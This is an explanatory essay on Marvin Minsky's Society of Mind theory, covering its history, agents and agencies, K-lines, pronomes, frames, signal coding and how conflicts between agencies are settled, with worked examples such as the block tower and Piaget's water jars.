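# The Society of Mind and the question of whether one intelligence is many agents

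## The idea of one mind as many agents, and its origins to 1980

The society of mind is the theory that a mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent by itself. The American computer scientist Marvin Minsky developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from the early 1970s, at first with the mathematician and educational theorist Seymour Papert, and set it out in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). Minsky and Papert came to the theory largely by trying to build a robot, so it belongs to the history of artificial intelligence as much as to psychology. Researchers now ask a question descended from this work, whether an advanced AI system is one agent or a collection of them.

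Minsky's standard example is a child building a tower of blocks. Saying that the child builds it is true but doesn't explain how. In *The World of Blocks*, an early section of the book, Minsky supposes that the child's mind contains a process called Builder that specialises in making towers. Builder can't do this alone, so it calls on Add to put one more block on top. That is still too much for one process, so Add calls on others, such as Find and Get. See has to recognise blocks of any colour and size, even half-hidden ones, and Move has to steer the arm without knocking the tower or hitting the child's face. The processes must also work together, so that Find doesn't choose, and Grasp doesn't take, a block that is supporting the tower.

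### The homunculus problem

The child's block-stacking cannot be explained by supposing that something inside her head looks at the scene, understands what a tower is, decides where the next block should go and gives orders to the hand. This inner manager would itself have to see, understand and decide, which are the abilities that need explaining. Explaining the manager in the same way would require another manager inside it, and so on without end. Philosophers call such a figure a homunculus, Latin for "little man", and the regress it starts is the homunculus problem. Minsky argues in the *Prologue* to his book that an account of the mind in terms of parts with thoughts and feelings of their own is circular. He compares it to a chess-playing machine that, as Edgar Allan Poe argued, had a human player hidden inside.

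Minsky avoids the regress with a rule for building explanations. Any part that does something complicated is explained as a group of parts that do simpler things, until no remaining part needs any intelligence. A homunculus explanation never ends because each level has the same ability as the one above it. Under Minsky's rule each level does less, so the explanation can end at something like a few switches that turn one another on and off. No part at any level has to oversee everything. Minsky still held this view two decades later. Closer to Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind* quotes him as saying of the brain that "there's no place that knows everything".

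In *The World of Blocks*, Minsky argues that the knowledge of how to build a tower lies in how the mind's parts are connected, because no single part contains it and the mind has nothing besides its parts. A list of what each part does separately therefore leaves out half of the explanation. He warns readers to expect a sense of loss, because the smallest parts will seem "dry as dust".

The rule describes what a finished theory of mind would have to look like but does not supply one. Minsky more or less concedes this about Find, which could hardly tell which blocks are free for use unless it "understood" the scene in light of what it was trying to do. That requires a theory of understanding and a theory of how a machine can have a goal, and the sketch of Builder contains neither. Much of the difficulty remains inside the boxes labelled See and Find. Researchers would have to try explaining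 such boxes, one after another, using only simpler boxes to find out whether it can be done.

### Two senses of "agent"

Minsky called his small processes "agents". *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003), a history and technical review of the theory, compares each one in scale to a simple subroutine or data structure. A *simple agent* is a small process that does one limited thing and has no intelligence of its own, and an *agency* is a group of simple agents that together do what none of them can do alone. The same mechanism can be treated as an agent or an agency, depending on the purpose. A driver treats the steering wheel as an agency for changing the car's direction, without caring how it works. When the steering fails, a mechanic does better to treat the wheel as one agent among several, which turns a shaft that turns a gear that pulls a rod. Builder, likewise, seems from the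 outside to know how to build towers, but no such knowledge can be found anywhere inside it.

In economics, philosophy and most present-day writing about AI, "agent" has nearly the opposite meaning. A *goal-directed agent* is a system whose behaviour is well predicted by assuming that it pursues goals in the light of beliefs. A good chess program is one example, because an opponent can anticipate many of its moves without reading its code by assuming that it is trying to win and knows the position on the board. Grasp is not an agent in this sense, because "It closes the hand when something switches it on" predicts everything it does, and attributing beliefs to it would add nothing. Minsky sometimes blurs this distinction. In his *Prologue*, he describes a person holding a cup of tea, whose grasping agents "want" to keep hold of the cup while the thirst agents "want" the tea drunk. He is using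 "want" figuratively, since he also writes there that each agent can only do some simple thing that needs no mind or thought at all.

The debate about AI uses some further terms. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, and an ideally consistent agent chooses the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. If such an agent assigns 10 to one outcome, 0 to another and 6 to a third, it will choose the third for certain over an even chance of the first two, because the gamble has an expected value of 5. A *unified agent* is a system whose choices as a whole fit one set of beliefs and one set of preferences. A *subagent* is a part of a larger system that is itself usefully described as a goal-directed agent. *Reinforcement learning* trains a program by letting it try actions and giving it numerical rewards, so that it becomes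 more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. A *language model* is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT and similar assistants are built on language models.

These terms let us separate two questions that the phrase "one mind or many" combines. The first is what parts a system has and how they are connected. The second is which description best predicts the behaviour of the whole, and the answer to the first does not settle it. A firm and a parliament both consist of many people, but a competitor may forecast the firm's prices quite well by treating it as a single profit-seeker, while a forecaster who credits the parliament with one set of wishes will often be wrong. Minsky's theory is mainly about how a mind is built. It holds that a mind has many parts and that the smallest of them are mindless, which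 is compatible with the whole person being either a unified agent or at odds with herself. A system with many parts also need not contain any subagents. Builder has many parts, for example, but a part such as Grasp has no wants.

### Pandemonium and the "single personality"

Programs built from many cooperating parts are older than Minsky's theory. In November 1958 Oliver Selfridge, also of MIT, presented one of the best known at a symposium at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, as History of Information's *Selfridge's Model for Learning and Adaptation to a Complex Environment* records. Selfridge (1959), in *Pandemonium*, described a machine for recognising patterns, made of components he called demons, which are arranged in four levels. Data demons at the bottom store the image and pass it on. Computational demons each perform a calculation on it, and in the usual textbook version each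 looks for one feature, such as a straight stroke. Cognitive demons, one for each pattern the machine can recognise, weigh these results and produce a "shriek" that is louder the better the evidence fits their pattern. A decision demon at the top picks the pattern with the loudest shriek.

Take a printed R. The feature demons report a long upright stroke, a closed curve at the top and a short slanting leg. If each feature counts for one point, the R demon, which listens for all three, shrieks at 3. The P demon listens only for the upright and the curve and reaches 2. The Z demon, waiting for two horizontal strokes and a long diagonal between them, stays silent, and the decision demon announces R. Now smudge the leg. R and P are level at 2, and if the machine makes a mistake it will say P and not Z, which is also the mistake a person would be likely to make on a bad photocopy. (The points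 are invented for the example; a real machine would give some features more weight than others.)

No part of this arrangement understands letters. The decision demon sits where one would expect the homunculus, but it only compares volumes and has no information about what an R looks like. Oxford University Press' *Sensation & Perception*, a textbook that includes a working demonstration of Pandemonium, attributes the model's fame partly to Selfridge's entertaining description of it and partly to later discoveries showing that the primate brain has a similar structure in some important ways.

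Selfridge gave two reasons for having many demons work side by side. Handling data in parallel is often easier and more natural, and a collection of nearly independent modules is easier to modify than a machine in which every part acts on every other at once. Minsky later used evolution to argue for the same kind of separation. In *ONR Final Report 1988* (Minsky, 1988), an account of his work for the US Office of Naval Research, he imagines a gene whose product comes to serve both the heart and the brain. The animal benefits at first because it does more with less. After that, almost any change that improves the substance for the heart will make it worse for the brain, so neither organ can easily improve. The usual solution is an accidental duplication of the gene, which lets one copy change while the other keeps doing the old work. This argument is about what can be improved over time and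 does not support the idea that the separate parts have purposes of their own.

Pandemonium only recognises patterns. Stacking blocks also takes a sequence of steps, each depending on the last, and in the early 1960s the leading view of how to program such a task was quite different from Pandemonium's design. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1962 that the problem solver should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net" (quoted by Singh). A goal net is a network of goals and the smaller goals that serve them. For example, raising the tower requires getting a block, which requires freeing the hand. Newell's problem solver works on one goal at a time and carries a single context throughout, with everything it has learned so far available.

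With J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, Newell had claimed to remove the mystery from problem solving by showing that properly organised sequences of simple processes could solve complex problems with nothing more added, not even a homunculus (Newell et al., 1958). Minsky agreed that simple processes were enough, but he and Newell differed about how to organise them. Newell favoured processes that took turns within one shared context, while Minsky favoured many running at once, each with its own way of representing its part of the world. Newell kept to the unified approach, and his later system Soar was an attempt at a single architecture for all of cognition.

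### The block-copying robot

Towards the end of the 1960s Minsky, Papert and their students were connecting a mechanical hand and a television camera to a computer, to make a robot that could look at a structure of children's blocks and build a copy. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, addressed to the US Defense Department's research agency, describes how slowly this went. Several years earlier the laboratory had been proud when its program could see a single cube well enough to add it to a tower, provided the cube stood alone, well lit and free of shadows. By the year before the proposal, the system could interpret a group of objects that partly hid one another, take it apart and rebuild it in mirror image.

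Minsky recalls in *Easy Things Are Hard*, another section of *The Society of Mind*, that it took several years to develop Move, See, Grasp "and hundreds of other little programs". The agents he describes in the mind of a child building a tower thus have the names of programs he and his students had written. He says this experience, more than anything he and Papert had learned about psychology, led them to the idea of societies of mind. He adds that it left them wondering whether even a thousand such small skills would be enough for a child to fill a pail with sand.

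They were most struck that no method worked well alone. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision; it also had to use knowledge about which kinds of objects were likely to be there. In a passage that Singh quotes, Minsky says that this impressed on them the idea that "only a society of different types of processes could possibly suffice". The project showed that each method available at MIT around 1970 was too weak on its own, even for toy blocks, and that combining them helped. It could not rule out that a better or better-trained single method would be enough. Minsky's statement is also a recollection, published in 1986, after he had spent more than ten years on the theory. Still, the experience did count against the picture of the lone explorer, who in Singh's telling was being overwhelmed by the number of tasks and subtasks in ordinary seeing and grasping.

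### From frames to K-lines

Minsky's first published response was a 1974 memo on what he called frames, structured packets of knowledge about familiar kinds of situations. He complained that the "chunks" of reasoning, language, memory and perception in existing theories were too small and too loosely organised to explain the speed and power of thought, and that facts should be more closely connected to the procedures that use them. Although Minsky was calling for larger chunks, Singh links frames to the later theory of tiny agents because frames came with procedures attached and many could work at once. The memo included an essay by Scott Fahlman, then a student at MIT, in which any number of frames could be active at once, each making its contents available unless something specifically cancelled them. Minsky later called the essay one of the clearest images of how societies of mind might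 work.

In the middle of the decade Minsky and Papert tried to write the book together. They had a substantial draft by 1976 and then gave up because, Minsky said, the ideas were not mature enough. The passages Singh reproduces suggest that the idea of an agent was one of these. The draft describes the mind as a community of agents, none of which "by itself, has significant intelligence". But it also says that everyone knows what it is like to talk to oneself, that these discussions really happen, and that the participants, which it calls "sub-persons", really "exist". Some hold useful knowledge, some have strategies for dealing with other agents, and some are "censors" that keep forbidden thoughts from arising.

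A participant in a conversation is much more than a switch. In the terms used above, the sub-persons sound like subagents, while the agents without significant intelligence are simple agents, and the draft uses one word for both. The two statements are compatible if each sub-person is a large agency with simple agents underneath, but then the layers in between would have to supply most of the explanation, and these passages contain little about them.

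Hewitt, a colleague at MIT, was meanwhile turning the social metaphor into a programming method. In *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence*, Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger (1973) proposed building programs entirely from one kind of object, the actor. Three years later, in *Viewing Control Structures as Patterns of Passing Messages*, Hewitt (1976) took Newell's sentence about the single personality as the field's conventional metaphor and proposed a "society of experts" to supplement it. An actor has a rule for what to do when a message arrives and a list of other actors it can refer to. Everything happens by sending messages, with no action at a distance and no global state. For instance, to compute the factorial of 3 (3 × 2 × 1), an actor that receives the number 3 can request the factorial of 2, wait for the reply and multiply it by 3. The request for 2 leads to a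 request for 1, and the answers come back in reverse order. A procedure that calls itself, which looks like a special device in an ordinary program, becomes a pattern of requests and replies.

One benefit Hewitt expected was that experts could work in parallel, which records of individual people's thinking show little sign of. Another was that experts could demand to know why they were working on a task, or ask another expert to justify a claim, which would make goals and reasons explicit. His long-term model was the scientific community, which publishes and tests theories. He also avoided the homunculus, since each expert could itself be a society, and so on down to primitive actors.

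Minsky and Papert's agents could not take part in such a community. As Singh reports, they held that a typical agent was too simple to make sense of what most of the others might tell it, and that few messages were simple enough to be exchanged "like currency". A message is useful only if the receiver can interpret it, and giving every agent the ability to interpret all the others would bring back some of the understanding that the theory was supposed to build up from nothing. Minsky stated the alternative most plainly in his 1988 report, which extended the point to whole agencies. Agencies use different internal languages and cannot understand one another, so each must learn to exploit the others for their effects, more than to cooperate with them, without knowing how those effects come about. Other agencies have to manage the specialists and prevent conflicts over limited resources, and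 they work from summaries because the full detail would overwhelm them.

Papert turned to theories of education that grew out of the joint work, and Minsky carried on alone. "Plain Talk about Neurodevelopmental Epistemology" (1977) presented "The Society of Minds", which combined ideas from AI with those of Sigmund Freud and the child psychologist Jean Piaget. In the extracts Singh gives, agents form "local, quasi-political hierarchies", and a coherent personality emerges at the end of development from the interactions of doers, critics and censors. On this view a mind has to achieve unity, and some minds may achieve little of it. Minsky anticipated that colleagues would "cry out for more lower-level details" and answered that the detail of a theory misses the point if machines that use it cannot be made to think. His answer had some merit, given how little anyone knew about the overall organisation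 of a mind, but without the details no one could yet build the theory and see whether it worked.

*K-Lines* (Minsky 1979), an MIT memo that became a journal article in 1980, made the more definite proposal that remembering something means switching back on some of the agents that were active when one first had the idea. This relies on the notion of a partial mental state, meaning a subset of the agencies operating at a given moment, which makes sense only if a mind has parts that can be in different states at once. In a passage quoted by Singh, Minsky wrote that one could say little about mental states if the mind were "a single, unitary thing". He compared the mind's large-scale organisation to that of a human administration, with divisions for language, long-range planning and so on, each containing a multitude of specialists. Each specialist is very limited. It recognises certain patterns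 of activity among a few neighbours and responds by changing its own state, so it does not need to understand messages.

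## How agents remember and communicate in The Society of Mind

Builder can be called an agent or an agency depending on the viewpoint, and Minsky uses the two words inconsistently. In *The World of Blocks* he writes that "as agency" Builder seems to know its job, and that as agent it cannot know anything. In a later text that Singh quotes, he does roughly the reverse, using "agent" for a process seen from outside as a single thing and "agency" for the structure that produces its behaviour. The later usage is easier to follow, and the choice does not affect the theory.

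A harder problem arises when the child has to put an apple in a pail, because Get, which worked for blocks, must now lead to an apple in the hand. As Minsky points out in *Communication Among Agents*, Get doesn't get anything itself. It only turns on Find and Grasp at the proper time. Only the lowest agents, Look-for and Grasp, deal with physical objects, and Minsky calls all the others "middle-level managers". A human manager would ask for an apple rather than a block, but Get is too specialised to interpret such a sentence, let alone compose one. Minsky proposes that Look-for looks for an apple and not a fork because other parts of the mind are already in a state that has to do with apples. Most of the mechanisms he describes concern how those parts get into such states and how long they stay in them.

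### K-lines and partial mental states

In the book's section *K-Lines*, Minsky proposes that the mind keeps each thing it learns close to the agents that learned it, rather than in a separate store. When someone solves a problem or has a good idea, a K-line (short for "knowledge-line") attaches itself to the simple agents active at that moment. The K-line is only a list of those agents, with no description of the problem or the solution. Activating it later arouses the same agents, which puts the person into much the same state as before.

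Minsky illustrates this with an analogy from Kenneth Haase, a student at MIT's AI laboratory. Before repairing a bicycle, a man covers his hands in red paint so that it marks every tool he uses. The next time a bicycle breaks, he starts by taking out all the red tools. If he uses blue paint for plumbing, some tools will have both colours, just as one agent can belong to many K-lines. Minsky acknowledges that the paint also marks tools that didn't help, such as a wrench that was too big. He says that K-lines would need "more clever policies" to deal with this but does not say what they are. Some of this extra material may be useful, since Singh notes that a K-line can also bring back false starts and unexpected discoveries that the finished solution leaves out.

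Suppose agents A, C and D were active when a child solved problem P, and a K-line recorded them. Later, A, B and E are active as she works on a different problem. Something in her mind detects a possible resemblance to P and activates the K-line, which adds C and D to the active agents. That may be what she needs, unless D and E interfere with each other. *Re-membering* sets out three policies for such conflicts: the remembered agent wins, the present agent wins, or both shut down. Minsky is wary of the first because old states that came back too strongly would wipe out the work in progress. Ideally, the K-line would activate only the old agents that help with the new problem, but he thinks that is too much to expect of any simple strategy.

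The K-line in this example does not set B and E, so its result is a *partial* mental state. Minsky simplifies by assuming that every agent is either on or off. In *Partial Mental States* he defines a total state as a list of which agents are active and which are quiet, and a partial state as one that specifies only that certain agents are active. A mind therefore has exactly one total state at any moment but can be in many partial states at once, as when a person listens to a friend while looking for the door. If a K-line restored a total state, it would switch off B and E, and the child would lose everything he or she had worked out about today's problem.

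Partial states also combine. "Small", "white" and "ball" arouse agents in different agencies, so a small white ball is easy to imagine. "Round" and "square" compete for the same shape agents, and if neither prevails soon, the imagined object may have no definite shape. This follows from a rule about conflict between agencies that Minsky applies throughout the book.

### Why memories attach most firmly in the middle

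A K-line that brought back everything would be nearly useless even without clashes. Minsky's remedy is the level-band, in which the K-line attaches firmly to agents at one level of detail and more loosely to agents above and below it. The loose attachments give way whenever other agents compete with them.

In *Level-Bands*, Minsky gives the example "Jack is flying his kite." A listener who has mostly seen red, diamond-shaped kites will imagine one. If she then hears that the kite is green, the strongly aroused agents for green suppress the weakly aroused ones for red, and the rest of the picture can stay the same. He calls such weakly held details default assumptions. They also lead the listener to assume that Jack has hands and feet, though nobody mentioned them.

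In *Fringes*, Minsky gives a different reason for weakening the attachments at each end. At the lower end, too much detail makes an old memory hard to match to anything new. Someone who examined a kite under a microscope would learn the features of its particular bits of paper and string, and could perhaps identify that kite again but no other. At the upper end, the danger is that old goals will displace present ones. A child who learned to stack blocks while making a tower, and now wants to build a house, needs the stacking without the wish for a tower. The weak upper attachments still bring old goals to mind, but these take over only when nothing in the present is more compelling. At the extreme, a perfect memory would make her relive a past moment so fully that she forgot why she had wanted to remember it.

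K-lines can attach to other K-lines as well as to simple agents, so later memories can build on earlier ones. *Knowledge-Trees* applies the same restriction to these connections, so that a new K-line picks up older ones only within a limited band and doesn't fill up with detail. The argument for limits at both ends is persuasive, but it doesn't establish where the middle is. A level-band can have a middle only if its agents can be ranked in some way. Builder's agents have an obvious order, from the goal of a tower down to the movement of a finger, but it is much less clear how to rank the agents involved in, say, a memory of a quarrel.

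### Nemes and nomes

Minsky divides K-lines into two broad types, nemes and nomes. Nemes represent things, and a mind acquires them mostly through experience. Nomes control what agencies do with their representations, and their effects depend more on genetic design than on learning. Singh compares nemes to the data lines in a computer and nomes to its control lines.

A *polyneme* is an agent that sends the same signal to several agencies and has a different effect on each. In *Polynemes*, the agent for the word "apple" sets the colour agency to red, the shape agency to round and the size agency to apple-sized. The signal itself contains none of this information. Each agency has its own K-line, already trained to respond to the apple signal by arousing the right partial state within that agency. The mind therefore needs no shared definition of "apple", but each agency must learn its own response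 to every polyneme it receives.

Properties can also arouse the idea they belong to. *Closing the Ring* describes a recogniser for apples that takes signals for five properties and becomes active when any three are present. If a person thinks of an apple's substance, taste and thin peel, the recogniser arouses the apple polyneme, which then calls up the colour and shape. The threshold has to be low enough for a few cues to activate the recogniser, but a low threshold also lets the wrong cues activate it. Singh adds that networks of these loops can get stuck on a mistaken interpretation, and that Minsky therefore supposes there are many other agents that weed out such errors.

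*Micronemes* supply context that people often have no words for. "Boston" may suggest the American Revolution, a place on a map, a university or a style of cooking. In *Micronemes*, Minsky hypothesises that each sense has an agent that learns to recognise certain combinations of micronemes, such as those for "outdoors" or "conflict". One microneme has little influence by itself, but forty independent on-off micronemes can distinguish 2⁴⁰ situations, or about a trillion, because each one doubles the total.

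An *isonome* is a nome that has the same kind of effect on every agency it reaches. One might make the colour, shape and size agencies each save their current state in short-term memory. The apple polyneme reaches the same three agencies but would set each to a different state. A *pronome* controls short-term memory for a particular role, such as the thing to be moved or the place to put it. In this way, a pronome resembles the word "it", which can refer to a table in one sentence and a block in the next. In *Pronomes and Polynemes*, Minsky describes a pronome as a "temporary K-line", with connections that last only for the current task.

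With these parts, Get can do its work without sending any description of an apple. Hearn (2002), in *A K-Line-Based Language for Artificial Intelligence Programming*, a doctoral proposal at MIT with Minsky as one of its readers, describes the steps. To pick up an apple, an agent first puts the visual agency into its apple state, which briefly makes that agency "hallucinate" an apple. The agent then turns on a grasping agent. The visual agency is now predisposed to notice any apple in the scene, so the grasping agent works on whatever vision has picked out. The apple state is part of ordinary seeing, and here it also serves as the message.

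This is enough for one object, but the child must also keep the pail in mind. Pronomes keep the two separate. In *Generalizing with Pronomes*, Minsky assigns the apple to the Object pronome, the apple's location to Origin and the pail's location to Destination. The procedure that moves the apple can later move a block to the top of a tower, because it refers only to these roles.

*Paranomes* link pronomes in different agencies so that a change in one produces a matching change in the others. In Singh's example, one agency represents the pail's position relative to the child's body, and another represents its position in the room. When someone moves the pail, a paranome updates both. Singh suggests that agents in Minsky's theory may most commonly not communicate at all, since an agent often finds the information it needs already available in its own terms.

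### Frames and trans-frames

In 1974 Minsky described packets of knowledge that he called frames, and in the book he treats them as something that could be built from these parts. A frame has terminals, places where other structures attach, and each terminal normally holds a default assumption until better information replaces it. A *trans-frame* is a frame for a change from one situation to another. Its basic pronomes are Origin, Destination, Difference and Trajectory, and *Trans-Frame Pronomes* adds roles such as Actor, Vehicle, Goal and Obstacle.

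Minsky's example in *How Trans-Frames Work* is the sentence "Jack drove from Boston to New York on the turnpike with Mary."

 The roles fill up as follows:

| Role | What fills it |
|---|---|
| Actor | Jack |
| Origin | Boston |
| Destination | New York |
| Trajectory | the turnpike |
| Vehicle | a car, which the sentence never mentions but "drove" implies |
| Difference | being in New York instead of Boston |

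Mary has no obvious place among the roles Minsky lists, so the frame would need either a pronome for companions or a second actor.

In *How Trans-Frames Work*, each terminal can be a simple AND-agent, which becomes active only when both of its inputs are. One input comes from the frame for a particular trip and the other from a pronome. If someone asks where Jack ended up, the question arouses the Destination pronome while the trip's frame is active, and the AND-agent between them arouses the polyneme for New York. The pronome alone would bring to mind the destination of every journey the listener remembers, and the frame alone would bring up Boston and New York together without indicating which was the destination. Minsky suggests that each terminal of a new frame could start with an unused K-line and come to represent whatever that K-line learns.

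Frames of this shape can also be linked into chains. If Jack later drives from New York to Philadelphia, the destination of his first trip is the origin of his second, and a process that matches the two can infer that he has gone from Boston to Philadelphia. Minsky thinks a mind needs some standard form like this because skills for using a representation take a long time to develop. A mind that invented a new form for every idea would never get good at using any of them. He traces the scheme to the AI researcher Roger Schank, and recalls in *The Frame Idea* that his own notion of pronomes became definite only while he was writing the book and reworking Schank's ideas.

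In the same section, Minsky says he was surprised that frames became popular while frame-arrays, which he thought more important, did not. A frame-array is a group of frames that share terminals. Singh's example is a cube seen from several viewpoints, with one frame for each view and the cube's sides linked across the frames. When one view doesn't help, the mind can switch to another, which already has much of the information attached.

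### Signals without a shared language

Two agencies that each had a rich language might manage some translation. Minsky argues, in a passage that Singh quotes, that translation is harder for simple agents, because the less an agent does, the less likely it is that anything another agent does will correspond to it. An agent that can only open or close a hand has no state that could stand for "red". Larger agencies may do better. Singh reports that Minsky proposed a way for agencies within a single mind to exchange complex descriptions, modelled on his account of how people explain ideas to each other. Minsky supposes that a speaker explains an idea by building a second copy of it in her own mind, and that each step of the building triggers a word. The listener's mind turns those words back into steps and builds a similar structure, if it has suitable processes. The mechanism works only if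 the two sides agree well enough about what the words stand for.

Most simple agents have to manage with signals that carry no meaning of their own, and running a separate wire from every agent to every other to deliver them would take up an enormous amount of space. Minsky describes two ways to reduce the wiring. In *Connections*, he suggests that a K-line need not reach every agent it recalls, since a representative sample should be enough to bring back the main features of a state. In *Connection Lines*, he explains a coding scheme that Calvin Mooers invented in 1946. Each transmitting agent excites a random subset of a shared bundle of wires, and a receiving agent responds when all the wires of one particular subset are on. Ten wires with five to a signal give 252 possible subsets, enough to serve a few hundred transmitters, but only one at a time. With three signals at once, nearly nine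 wires in ten would be on, and many receivers would respond to signals that no agent had sent.

A larger bundle cures this. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from the book. Take 100 wires, let each signal use 10 of them, and suppose three signals are active. Any given wire has a 0.9 chance of being missed by one signal and a 0.9³ = 0.729 chance of being missed by all three, so about 27% of the wires are on. A receiver waiting for some fourth signal goes wrong only if all 10 of its wires happen to be among them. Treating the wires as independent, the chance is

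0.271¹⁰ ≈ 0.000002,

or about 2 in a million. (Each signal uses exactly 10 wires, so they are not quite independent, and an exact count gives about 0.6 in a million.) Meanwhile the number of possible signals has grown to about 17 trillion, against 100 if each signal had a wire to itself.

These odds apply to one receiver, and a society with ten million receivers would still produce several false responses at any moment. Minsky's own example is therefore larger, with 10,000 wires, about 50 wires per signal and 100 signals active at once. He puts the chance of wrongly arousing a particular receiver at less than one in a trillion. By the same arithmetic, about 39% of the wires are on in his example, a larger share than in the small one, but false responses are rarer because all of the roughly 50 wires a receiver checks must be on at once.

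Minsky praises the economy of random wiring, but in *Distributed Memory* he calls using it alone "a bad idea", because an agency would find it very hard to learn how to exploit another through wires that mean nothing individually. He expects small groups of wires to acquire local significance and to turn out to be the micronemes. This would make the signals easier to learn from, but it weakens the calculation, because wires for related ideas such as "outdoors" and "hunting" would tend to be on together. Signals for related ideas would then share more wires than they would by chance, and receivers would confuse them more often. Minsky gives no error rate for this arrangement.

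### What a programmer could build

Several of these parts are definite enough to program almost directly. A K-line is a list of agents, and activating it switches on every agent in the list. The apple recogniser counts to three, a terminal needs one AND-agent, and Mooers's code takes a few lines. The decisions around these parts are harder to program because Minsky does not specify which experiences should get a K-line, how the mind leaves out the wrench that didn't fit, or what detects that today's problem resembles an old one. His account of roles is also loose. The Origin pronome stands for the apple in one section and for the apple's location in another, so a programmer would have to choose.

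Short-term memory is the largest gap in the book's account. In *Anatomy of Memory*, Minsky supposes that every substantial agency has units that quickly store and restore its state, but he says no one yet knows how memories control themselves in the brain. Hearn needed to settle this to design a programming language. He found no detailed mechanism for temporary K-lines in the book and considered two possible ones.

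In his first model, a temporary K-line is an ordinary K-line that forms very fast and includes a marker for its role. When the goal is to fetch an apple, the visual agency records its apple state together with an agent called "target". When the eyes later find an apple, the K-line recognises it and turns "target" on, and the grasping agent acts. But the next target may be a glass of water, so the old link has to fade at the right speed. Calling up the apple state may also disturb an agency that is looking at something else. Recognising an office is harder still, because the desk, the whiteboard and the computer pass through the same visual agency one at a time, and the office frame needs to register all of them together.

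Hearn's second model gives each agency a separate copy of itself for every pronome it uses. The apple can sit in the "target" copy while the visual agency keeps looking at the room, and the copies can hold the desk and the whiteboard until the office frame recognises the combination. This solves all three problems but needs a good deal of extra machinery. It also seems to require each copy to learn separately what an apple looks like. Hearn agrees that this would be biologically implausible but argues that the problem is only apparent. He suspected that the first model was closer to how human working memory works, but he based his language on the second because it was easier to program.

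Minsky acknowledges under "Simulation" in his *Glossary and Bibliography* that nobody had yet simulated the theories in *The Society of Mind*, partly because older computers were too small and slow, and partly because the theories "are not specified clearly enough".

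## How the agents settle conflicts, correct errors and produce a sense of self

K-lines and pronomes put agents into useful states, but they don't resolve conflicts between agencies that need the same arm. Most children like knocking towers down as well as building them, so in *Conflict* Minsky gives the child a second agency, Wrecker. If Wrecker becomes active when there is nothing to smash, it can switch on Builder to make something. Eventually the tower is tall enough that Wrecker would knock it over, while Builder would add another block.

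The simplest policy would give Wrecker priority, because Wrecker activated Builder. Minsky thinks a real child's mind would be more complicated. Builder and Wrecker might both work under Play-with-Blocks, which has to hold off Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. All of these belong to Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. The sketch has no higher agency to choose among those three.

### The principle of non-compromise

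Minsky's rule for such disputes is that the longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, "the weaker becomes that agent's status among its own competitors", a wording that Nygren's *Glossary of Terms* copies from the book. If Builder and Wrecker keep blocking each other, Play-with-Blocks weakens and playing with dolls may replace it. If that doesn't end the trouble, Play weakens too, and Eat or Sleep takes control.

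In an invented example, the strongest agency controls the child. Play starts at 10 and Eat at 4, and Eat gains a point a minute as she gets hungrier. If the game goes well, Play stays at 10 and Eat catches up after six minutes. If Builder and Wrecker are deadlocked and Play loses a point a minute, Eat catches up after three. Minsky points out that Eat would have won eventually, because hunger and tiredness grow stronger the longer they go unrelieved.

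No agent has to understand the dispute or compare the competitors' strengths. Play loses strength because its subordinates are slow, and Minsky applies the same penalty when they are slow through incompetence. Selfridge's Pandemonium needed a decision demon to find the loudest shriek, but Minsky's *Glossary and Bibliography* describes cross-exclusion, in which each agent inhibits all the others so that only one can stay active.

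Under this rule, after four minutes the child keeps playing if the blocks have gone well and eats if they haven't, although she is equally hungry in both cases. An outsider who predicted her behavior from one fixed ranking of food and play would get one of these cases wrong, unless the ranking also took her frustration into account.

An agency that loses control can keep working, so a child in bed may go on building towers in her head. Minsky uses this to explain why a child may kick her tower over when her parents call her away. Her Play agency no longer holds back her Wrecker agency, and a kick takes only a moment. Bargaining would avoid some of this waste, but he thinks the smallest agents know too little to negotiate. Larger agencies might manage it. Wrecker, for instance, might wait for one more block in return for a louder crash.

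In Singh's account of the principle, a manager treats a conflict as a sign that the problem needs reformulating, and brings in a third agent whose different perspective makes the conflict disappear. In the book's main statement, the manager loses its position rather than searching for such an agent, and whatever replaces it may have nothing to do with the dispute. If sleep takes over during a dispute about how tall a tower should be, the height remains unsettled.

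Other passages are closer to Singh's reading. In the glossary, the principle is that it may be better to ignore both conflicting agencies and yield control to another, independent one. In *Re-membering*, it means only that both sets of conflicting agents shut down. In all these versions, neither side wins and the mind does not average their demands, but the versions differ on what happens next. Singh's reading fits best with the book's account of how children learn to judge amounts.

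### Papert's principle and the water jars

*Piaget's Experiments* describes how Piaget showed children two short, wide jars holding equal amounts of water. He then poured the water from one into a tall, thin jar and asked which jar now had more. Younger children typically choose the tall one, while older children say the amounts are the same.

In *Priorities*, Minsky explains the younger child's answer with three agents. Tall responds "more" to a higher column of water, and Thin responds "less" to a narrower one. Confined responds "the same" if nobody has added or removed anything. After the pouring, all three disagree. A mind that always gave Tall priority would choose the tall jar.

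The remedy in *Papert's Principle* is to apply non-compromise and "look for help from other agencies". The child acquires two new managers, Appearance and History. Appearance passes on the answer from Tall or Thin when only one of them is active, but produces nothing when both are. History then bases the answer on Confined.

| What the child sees | Tall | Thin | Appearance | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
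| Two equally wide jars, one filled higher | more | inactive | more | more |
| Two jars filled to the same height, one thinner | inactive | less | less | less |
| Water poured from a wide jar into a tall, thin one | more | less | no answer | the same (from Confined, through History) |

Papert first proposed this explanation in the 1960s. Its general form is Papert's principle, that some of the most important steps in mental growth consist of "acquiring new administrative ways to use what one already knows". The old agents stay in place, and Minsky notes in *Reasoning About Amounts* that most adults, too, sometimes judge that the taller jar holds more. The theory would predict this of an adult who had not seen the pouring, since the agent Confined would have nothing to respond to.

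Minsky's explanation requires younger children to have the agent Confined already. If they lack it, the older child has gained a new skill, and the new manager explains much less of the change. Minsky admits that Confined's presence is harder to establish than that of Tall and Thin. His evidence is that many younger children can explain that the liquid stays the same when someone pours it back and forth. He also considers whether they take "more" to mean "higher", but notes in *About Piaget's Experiments* that most younger children still reach for the taller, thinner jar of orange juice when experimenters offer the choice without words. This counts against a purely verbal explanation, but a child who had yet to learn a single concept of quantity might reach for the same jar.

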